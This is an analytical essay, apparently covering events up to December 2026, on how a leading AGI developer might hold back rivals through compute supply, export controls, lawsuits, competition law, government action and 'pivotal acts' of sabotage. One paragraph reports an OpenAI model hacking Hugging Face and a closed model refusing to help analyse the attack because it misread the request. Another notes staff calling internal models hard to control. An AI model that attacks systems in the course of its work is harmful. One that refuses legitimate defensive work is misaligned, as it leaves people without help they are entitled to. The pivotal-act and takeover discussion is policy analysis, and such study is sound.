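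A shortage first drives out the buyers least able to pay more. The maker of a $200 phone can't absorb a large rise in the price of memory, but a company spending billions of dollars on a data centre can. To cut off Google's supply of memory, OpenAI would have to outbid the world's phone and computer makers and then Google itself, which makes large profits while OpenAI makes large losses.

### Why suppliers want many customers

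A memory maker that sold only to OpenAI would depend on one loss-making customer and could no longer get buyers to bid against each other. Competition law may also forbid exclusive contracts meant to shut out rivals.

Google has sold chips even to Anthropic, a direct competitor. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, at first through Google's cloud business. Epoch AI (2026) noted in April that Broadcom planned to begin selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. These sales help Google pay for designing its chips, and Google also benefits when Anthropic does well because it owns part of the company. If Google had refused, Anthropic could have bought more from Amazon and Nvidia.

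Google might decide differently if Anthropic were a few months from AGI. Existing contracts would limit what Google could do, but it could refuse to sell Anthropic any more chips. A leader that rents its compute from competitors is therefore easier to block than they are.

### US export controls on chips for China

Nvidia also wants to sell to Chinese developers, but the US government restricts which chips it can sell them. The controls began in 2022 and tightened over the following years. In January 2026, however, the government began to consider applications to sell Chinese customers the H200, a powerful chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which predates its current Blackwell chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029.

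Actual sales were far smaller. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. Parekh reports that the Chinese government had also been blocking imports of Nvidia chips and pressing companies to buy Chinese ones.

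Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in other countries. A US rule in force since 19 November restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Data centres that were already providing this much had 90 days to get a licence.

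The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. It makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs manufactured abroad.

Moonshot could be badly affected. According to Parekh, who summarises reporting by *The Information*, Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and these chips were vital to training Kimi K3. Moonshot has dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

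McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to go further and pass three measures by the end of the year. One would stop ASML from selling China its deep ultraviolet immersion machines, the most advanced lithography equipment that Chinese chipmakers can still buy. None of these controls would help one American developer against another.

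### Smuggling and Huang's testimony

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

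Senators pressed him about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. McGuire, citing the *New York Times*, says that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, a few weeks after the United States banned AI chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Megaspeed had no customers and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was a Singaporean company on paper. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers.

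In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He also said Nvidia had developed technology to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone. McGuire calls the affair a massive compliance failure, whether or not Nvidia knew what Megaspeed was doing. Huang did not tell the senators how many chips Megaspeed had received, so the public still does not know how much compute the controls failed to block.

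McGuire also describes a gap in the law. US rules do not forbid selling AI chips to Chinese companies inside the United States, so the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker could buy them without a licence. The affiliate had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers.

### How much compute Chinese developers have

Chinese chips are replacing Nvidia's within China. Nvidia's share of the country's market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Chinese suppliers together now have more than half of the market, but Nvidia's chips still dominate the training of frontier models, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

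Market shares are also a poor guide to how much compute China has. According to Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has as much computing power as 81,000 H100s. Cottier's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) puts this at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone came to about 25 times Horinger's capacity.

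High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is Huawei's main bottleneck in 2026, but Chinese factories are starting to make more of it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times, so Huawei's weaker chips will increasingly hold it back. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get at home, Huawei would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

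Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

### How long a compute shortage delays a rival

A rival with much less compute can stay fairly close because better software and training data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose this requirement falls threefold a year, and a rival has only a tenth of the compute that the leader used for its present model. After one year the rival would need a third of that compute, and after two years a ninth. It reaches the leader's present level once the requirement has fallen tenfold, which takes about two years and one month. In general:

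delay in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ rival's compute) / ln(yearly fall in the compute required)

A common estimate is that the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses this rate to calculate that a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year, which would cut the delay to one year. Its 80% interval ran from twofold a year, which would make the delay three years and four months, to fiftyfold, which would make it about seven months.

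Other estimates differ even more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model has used to reach each level of capability. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, partly a response to Epoch AI's work, finds that better algorithms reduce the compute needed only 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay the same. That figure leaves out better data, which Epoch AI thinks accounts for much of the progress.

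| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute required | Delay with a tenth of the leader's compute | Delay with a twenty-fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, algorithms only | 1.6-fold | 4.9 years | 6.8 years |
| Common earlier estimate | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 2.9 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1 year | 1.4 years |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months | 9 months |

The table assumes that the rival never gets more chips, but Chinese developers have been getting more. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Suppose the rival's compute also grows fivefold a year, so that it stays at a tenth of the leader's, while the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls tenfold a year. The rival's effective compute then grows 50-fold a year, and it reaches the leader's present level in about seven months.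 Chinese models also lag by about seven months on average, though the exact match is partly luck because the inputs are so uncertain.

Distillation can shorten the delay too. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that it narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. If distillation let the rival manage with a third as much compute, a one-year delay would shrink to about six months.

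A rival whose compute barely grows could take longer than the table suggests, because some improvements work better at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with the older type of network it replaced. In one comparison, as Epoch AI describes it, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same performance, and 26 times less when the compute was 30 times greater. Published estimates of software progress may therefore include gains that only developers with plenty of compute can get. But the paper's experiments used far less compute than a frontier model, so its conclusions about large models depend on extrapolation.

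### When the delay would keep growing

If the compute needed for AGI keeps falling, a rival with a limited supply of chips will eventually have enough to build it. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controls on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. For a government trying to keep such a model from a rival, chip controls provide time to prepare defences or negotiate.

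The leader will have moved further ahead by the time the rival reaches the leader's old level. If both have access to the same software improvements and their compute grows at the same rate, the rival stays about the same number of months behind. The lag increases if the leader's compute grows faster. Suppose the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, the rival's stays the same, and the compute required for a given capability falls tenfold a year for both. A rival that starts seven months behind would be about 12 months behind after one year and 17 after two.

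Automated research could make the lag grow even faster, because the side with more chips could run more AI researchers. Chip controls imposed before AGI could therefore matter much more after it. A leading American company would gain this advantage mainly over Chinese developers, since its large American competitors would also have plenty of chips to run AI researchers.

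## Using law and government against competitors

A leader can also sue its rivals, write contracts that restrict them, or ask lawmakers to keep them out of the market. In 2025 and 2026 these methods rarely stopped anyone from building or releasing a model. Governments hold the strongest legal powers, and in 2026 the US government used some of them against Anthropic, one of the leading developers.

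### Terms of use

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers from using their models to develop competing ones. The easiest way to enforce this rule is to close the customer's account. In August 2025, according to *Wired*, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms. OpenAI released GPT-5 a few days later, so losing Claude evidently didn't delay it for long.

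Going to court is less certain. No US court seems to have ruled on such a clause in a distillation case, and related rulings differ. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that limited what a customer could do with a database of phone listings, even though copyright might not have protected the listings. But in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge dismissed X's claims against a company that had copied posts from X's site. X did not own the copyright in its users' posts, and the judge would not let it use its terms to create a private copyright system. An AI developer that sued over copied answers could face the same objection.

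A company distilling a model can also buy saved answers from someone else's account without accepting the developer's terms. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, considers a ban on distillation technically unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Terms of use may therefore restrain an American competitor with assets and a reputation to lose, but they do little against a Chinese developer that uses false accounts to hide its identity.

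### Copyright and trade secrets

Copyright would also apply to people who never accepted a contract, but it gives little protection to a model's answers. A US appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a copyrighted work needs a human author. OpenAI's terms also give the customer whatever rights OpenAI has in an answer, so OpenAI has little basis for a copyright suit.

The first developer of AGI could use a lawsuit to put a small rival out of business, even with a weak case, but it could not do this to Google. Thomson Reuters brought a copyright suit against Ross Intelligence, a small company that had trained a legal search tool on summaries written by Thomson Reuters' editors. Ross closed in early 2021, less than a year after the suit began, because it could not pay for the case and attract new investment at the same time. A judge rejected its main defence, fair use, in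 February 2025, and Ross appealed.

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that a company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. It does not stop a rival from discovering the same thing independently or working it out from a product. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching employees to get xAI's secrets. *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (Brittain, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, finding that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced anyone to steal. She dismissed it again in June without letting xAI amend its complaint. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

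A leader with better evidence might get a court order that stops a rival from using a particular file or method, but it would still struggle to stop the rival from hiring the leader's staff and benefiting from their experience. The xAI case took about nine months without reaching a trial, which is much longer than a top model usually stays in first place.

The law is harder to use against foreign companies. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's Shanghai start-up and four other Chinese companies, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). Google could not have imposed these sanctions, and none of the five was among the Chinese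 developers near the frontier.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* recommends that companies accusing Chinese developers of theft complain to the US International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing goods out of the country. But in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), an appeals court held that the commission's power covers physical articles and not data sent electronically. Unless Congress changes the law, the commission probably could not block a model that Americans download.

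### What competition law allows a dominant developer to do

A company may legally become a monopoly by having the best product, but competition law limits what it can do to stay one. The rules are somewhat stricter in the European Union, where a company with half the market is presumed dominant. US courts usually look for a share of about two-thirds or more.

| Conduct | United States | European Union |
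|---|---|---|
| Exclusive contracts with suppliers or distributors | Illegal if they help a company keep a monopoly by closing much of the market to rivals | Illegal for a dominant company if they can shut out equally efficient rivals |
| Refusing to sell to a rival | Nearly always legal | Sometimes illegal if rivals cannot compete without the product |
| Buying a rival | Illegal if it may substantially lessen competition | Illegal if it would significantly impede competition |
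| Agreeing with rivals not to release a product | Usually illegal | Usually illegal, with a narrow exemption |

**Exclusive dealing.** In 2024 a US judge ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. The remedy, in September 2025, banned exclusive distribution contracts for Google's search engine and its Gemini app. Musk's companies sued Apple and OpenAI in 2025 over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone (Axios, *Musk companies sue Apple, OpenAI, accusing them of thwarting competition*, 2025).

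A leader that bought all of TSMC's capacity to keep chips from its rivals would risk an antitrust suit like the one against Google. But that case took nearly five years from complaint to remedy. Unless a court stepped in early, a leader could keep its rivals short of chips for as long as it needed, even if it eventually lost the case.

The US Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist generally has no duty to help its rivals. A narrow exception, from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), applies to a company that gives up a profitable arrangement to hurt a competitor. A company with AGI could therefore probably refuse to sell it to other AI developers in the United States, especially if it had never sold to them before.

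Denying competitors access is riskier in Europe. While investigating Meta in December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered it to suspend terms that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. Earlier that year, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about Google's Android Auto that a dominant company may have to open a platform to a rival's app even if the rival could survive without it. A developer that sold AGI to every kind of business except its competitors might have to defend that choice.

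The first developer of AGI could buy some start-ups, but it could not buy Google, and Beijing would be unlikely to let it buy DeepSeek. Companies can sometimes avoid a full merger by licensing a rival's technology and hiring its best people, as Google did in July 2025 when it paid $2.4 billion for a licence from the coding company Windsurf and hired its chief executive. Completed mergers can be hard to undo. In November 2025 a judge let Meta keep Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had bought more than a decade earlier, because the government had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly.

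**Agreements not to release.** If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to keep their next models off the market until they were safe, they would be jointly restricting output, which is one of the main things competition law forbids. EU law specifically prohibits agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

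### Whether safety is a defence

A safety motive would probably not make such an agreement legal in the United States. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The developers could argue instead that their agreement set a technical standard that customers valued, but that would be hard to argue about a joint decision to sell nothing.

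EU law can exempt an agreement that brings benefits consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves some competition in place. An agreement to delay releases briefly for joint testing might qualify. A dominant company that acts alone against products it considers dangerous has a weaker legal case. The toolmaker Hilti tried to justify keeping rivals' nails out of its nail guns by saying the nails were unsafe. In 1991 a European court ruled that removing dangerous products was a job for public authorities, not for a dominant company.

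A company does not need a safety defence to withhold its own model, and governments can make joint action by companies legal. The US Defense Production Act protects companies from antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved under the act. Companies may also lobby together for a law that binds everyone, and the Supreme Court has protected such lobbying since 1961, even when its purpose is to hurt competitors. A leading developer that wants to stop rivals' models therefore takes the least legal risk by asking the government to act, whether its motive is safety or competition.

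### Licences and safety rules

A licence can keep out companies that cannot afford to qualify for one. Suppose a licence to release a frontier model required $20 million a year of testing, security and legal work. That would be negligible for Google and Meta and 0.03% of Anthropic's $65 billion in annualised revenue, but more than a quarter of what MiniMax was earning in 2025.

US states have so far avoided this kind of barrier. Neither California nor Connecticut, for example, requires a licence to release a model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Connecticut's 2026 act protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut's AI Responsibility Act Brings New Rules for Developers and Businesses* (2026).

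A licensing system could also hurt the leader. Its model would be the first to reach a new level of capability, so regulators would have to work out how to test it. Suppose the first review takes six months, and the second takes three because the regulator has learned from the first. A rival that applies two months after the leader would get its licence a month before the leader does.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accuses the leading closed developers of seeking regulation to eliminate their open-source competition. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) cites an anonymous source close to the administration, who said that leading AI companies or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. A company can want a rule for safety reasons and also profit from it. Rules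 that cover every sufficiently capable model, including the leader's, are harder to use against competitors.

### The debate over Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. Within days of the launch, US officials accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model and began to discuss restricting Chinese models. Moonshot denied the accusation.

In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which Axios says would have effectively cut off US access without a licence. The White House also considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who opposed regulation blocked both ideas. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the US administration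 held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

After K3's launch, officials floated wider measures, including emergency powers to restrict transactions, a ban on government use and warnings from financial regulators. Just Security calls it puzzling to use export controls against a foreign product, because the product would be an import.

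Supporters of restrictions were mainly worried about security. Senator Cotton's office pointed out in a letter that defence contractors used coding tools from Cursor, whose coding agent was based on a Kimi model. But British and American government testers found that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). This weakened the case for treating K3 as an emergency, though it did not settle whether the model contained hidden flaws.

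The leading American AI developers did not agree on what protection to seek against Chinese open-weight models. In a letter, 179 AI companies opposed restrictions on these models. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them, although a ban would have removed some of their cheapest competition. Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open-weight models but wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models and action against distillation.

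Opponents could also point to a practical loss. When an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in July, a closed American model refused to help the company analyse the attack because it misclassified the request as hacking. Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 instead.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the U.S. government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. By 20 October the government had ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). The order takes some customers away from Chinese developers but does not apply to private companies.

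A broader ban would still have left K3 in circulation. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The government could order American cloud companies to stop offering the model, which would matter because few users have enough chips to run it themselves. But it could not delete copies in other countries, or easily recognise a copy that somebody had modified and renamed.

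Measures against a rival's next model are more promising for a leader. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Z.ai's next flagship model was late partly because of defences against distillation. Moonshot expected that losing its overseas computing power would lengthen the time between its major releases from the usual six months to a year or more.

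### When the government turns on the leader

Anthropic's contracts prohibited the US military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" instead, and it refused. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth determined on 3 March that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic's refusal.

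Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to fight two cases. In August Judge Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. She wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that would have barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

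On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thinks it probably will, because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

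Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It still released the top-scoring model in November and raised over $100 billion, so it kept its lead despite losing the Pentagon as a customer. The export control order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June was a more direct use of state power, since it stopped all sales for about two weeks. The majority's reasoning in September could also matter to the first developer of AGI, because a company that wants to decide who may use its system has to keep control of it, and a government may treat that control as a security risk.

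Private groups and US states have also gone to court. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They sued under California's law against unfair business practices. The practices the plaintiffs call unlawful include developing AGI and letting AI systems improve themselves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

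A court may well hesitate to halt a whole industry under a general consumer law. If the nonprofits won, the five companies would stop together, while Amazon, Moonshot and every other developer outside the case could continue. An order against one company would do more to change who leads. In September, Florida asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said afterward that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). OpenAI also said that policy should apply to the entire industry. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

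### A government-run project

A government could go further and take over AGI development. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI, like the Manhattan Project. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects some form of government project by 2027 or 2028 and argues that no start-up can be trusted to handle superintelligence.

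Security is the strongest argument for such a project, because a company is unlikely to withstand a major power's best spies without government help. A single project would also end the race between American companies, so it could pause for testing without an American rival overtaking it. The project could also have legal powers that no company has. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, only the US government could own fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. A similar law for AGI could exclude Google as easily as a start-up, but it would not bind China.

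Supporters also argue that elected officials have a better claim than a chief executive to decide who may build such a powerful system. The Pentagon dispute is a reason to doubt this, since the company wanted limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and the government wanted those limits removed. A project run by the executive branch would give a few officials both the most capable AI and the power to forbid competitors. Courts and Congress would need to be able to check that power, which would be difficult if most of the project's work were secret.

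Buying Anthropic and OpenAI at their autumn valuations would cost the government about $2.75 trillion, and the president probably could not seize them without authorization from Congress. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court made President Harry Truman return the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War.

The government could get much of the same control by less drastic means, such as placing officials inside the companies or using the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first. According to press reports, Hegseth threatened to use that act against Anthropic in February. The companies would keep their shareholders and staff, but officials could decide who received the best model. DuPont accepted a similar role in the Manhattan Project. It built and ran the main plutonium plant for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and the government owned the plant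 and everything it produced.

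## Stopping rivals by force or sabotage

Courts and regulators have little power over a foreign developer and can take years to act against a domestic one. Some people who expect AGI to be extremely dangerous have therefore argued that its first developer should use the system to stop everyone else, by force if necessary. A company that tried this alone would probably fail. A state could delay its rivals, but it would risk war, and its rivals could use the same methods against it.

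### Yudkowsky's argument for a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the argument in 2022. He reasons roughly as follows:

1. AI will not stop at human ability. A system far beyond it could kill everyone if it had the wrong goals, and current methods cannot reliably give it the right ones.
2. Developers have to get such a system right the first time, because a serious failure would leave nobody to try again.
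3. Developers cannot simply agree not to build it. Chips are everywhere, and algorithms keep improving. About two years after the leader could destroy the world, five others could too.
4. A leader that builds only a weak, safe system solves nothing, because somebody else will build a dangerous one, perhaps six months later.
5. While only one or a few developers have AGI, one of them must therefore use it to prevent everyone else from building an unsafe one.

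Yudkowsky calls this a "pivotal act". His usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the processors that train and run most AI models. He uses the example to show roughly how powerful the system would have to be, not to recommend the act. He thinks no weak and harmless system could do the job, because if there were a safe way to stop every AGI project, people could use it now.

A pivotal act can be something other than an attack. In another example from this literature, an AI makes software copies of 50 human researchers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal. In a single day, the copies would have 27 years to work on making AI safe. The leader would still have to use what the copies learned before a rival released something dangerous.

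People who reject the argument mostly dispute its first two steps. If developers can find and fix dangerous faults in weaker systems, and the fixes still work in stronger ones, several companies could build AGI without a catastrophe, and nobody would need to stop the rest. But if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, the leader may have less than the two years he estimates, because recent leads have been so short.

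### Critch's objection

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that some project would probably build an unsafe system if the world allowed it. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he denies that the first developer should therefore attack the others. He argues that the developer would probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reached AGI. It could show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and they could help bring in regulation.

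Critch also thinks that planning an attack would itself do harm. Rivals would hear of the plan from departing staff and fear for their property and even their physical safety. They would then have more reason to race, take risks and strike first. The company would need employees willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy, and he expects such people to distrust each other as well. Once the company had a powerful system, its employees would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could shut them down.

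In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch points out that these employees would also worry their own chief executive, because people willing to break into other companies for the greater good might take the AI and use it against their employer.

Critch wants humanity to be able to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, including by disabling hardware, but he objects to AGI developers planning the shutdown. He suggests that several states and companies could each build part of a worldwide system for detecting and disabling rogue AI.

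Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague, and that somebody would have to monitor the world's computers and decide what to do about countries that refused to take part. Another commenter argued that careful developers will already be slower than careless ones, so involving more institutions could make them too late. On this view, a company's avoiding harm by attacking nobody is little comfort if a rival then destroys the world.

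These replies show that Critch's alternative would also need coercion and might be slow, but they do not address his point that one company's secret plan would make its rivals more dangerous. A system run by several governments could publish its rules, so developers would know what would get them shut down. The single company's speed is an advantage only if its lead is long enough for it to act but too short for governments to respond.

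### What a company would need

To carry out the plan, a company would need several things at once, and most are hard to get without a state.

| What the plan needs | Could a company have it without a state? |
|---|---|
| A system strong enough to stop every rival | Possibly, after an intelligence explosion |
| Good reason to think the system will obey | Not in late 2026, when staff at Anthropic and OpenAI said their strongest internal models were hard to control |
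| A lead that outlasts the preparation | Only if it got much further ahead than any developer has been since GPT-4 |
| Secrecy | Doubtful, since the leading companies probably cannot keep out a determined major power |
| People willing to act | Perhaps a small team, but colleagues who disagreed could expose it |
| Protection from arrest and seizure afterwards | No |

Some of these requirements conflict. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its closest rival. If it spends two months checking that its system obeys and two more preparing to use it, the rival will get AGI a month before the company is ready, and can use it to defend itself. The company could skip the checks, but that might cause the disaster it was trying to prevent.

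The company might also depend on its targets. If Anthropic disabled the data centres of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, it would lose much of the computing power it rents.

The developer's own government would be another obstacle. One reader told Yudkowsky that the nearest authorities would arrest the team and seize its AI as soon as it acted. Yudkowsky admitted that he saw no realistic way for a developer to get into a position to carry out the GPU example, even if it had solved the problem of making AI obey. He did not expect the owners of any large AI company, or their governments, to knowingly approve a pivotal act. He found it easier to imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, forming an isolated team or making an emergency pact with Singapore. The reader doubted this would work, because larger countries would be tempted to take the system from a small one.

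In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on large training runs and said that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a line that MIRI's *Refining MAIM* quotes. States have the legal authority, intelligence services and armed forces that a company lacks, but some of the data centres they might want to destroy belong to countries with nuclear weapons.

### How large a military lead would have to be

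To stop a hostile state by force, the leader would need an advantage large enough to prevent retaliation, so the size of its lead matters more than reaching a threshold first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with an example of capability levels 30 and 15. A rival only one level behind could probably use its own AI to find and repair most of the weaknesses that the leader's AI could attack.

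They also cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that armies are slow to turn such advances into dominance. Military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. A leader with brilliant designs still has to manufacture the weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than other kinds of AI.

An intelligence explosion could quickly put one developer far ahead of its rivals, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would also make developers more likely to lose control of their systems. A company that has lost control of its AI does not have a decisive strategic advantage, however powerful the AI is.

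Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would be militarily decisive. He compares it to the American-led coalition's 20-to-30-year lead over Iraq in military technology in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had been preparing its defences for months, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

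Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks the leader could then find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces, including hidden submarines and missile launchers, before the rival could use them, and shoot down most of the missiles that survived.

If military technology advanced ten times as fast as it did in the 20th century, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of progress at the old rate, about the lead the coalition had over Iraq. A three-month lead would equal only two and a half years, and progress would have to be 80 times the old rate for it to equal 20. Aschenbrenner and his critics agree that the leader would need a large lead in military technology. They disagree about how quickly AI would create one and how soon the leader could turn its inventions into weapons.

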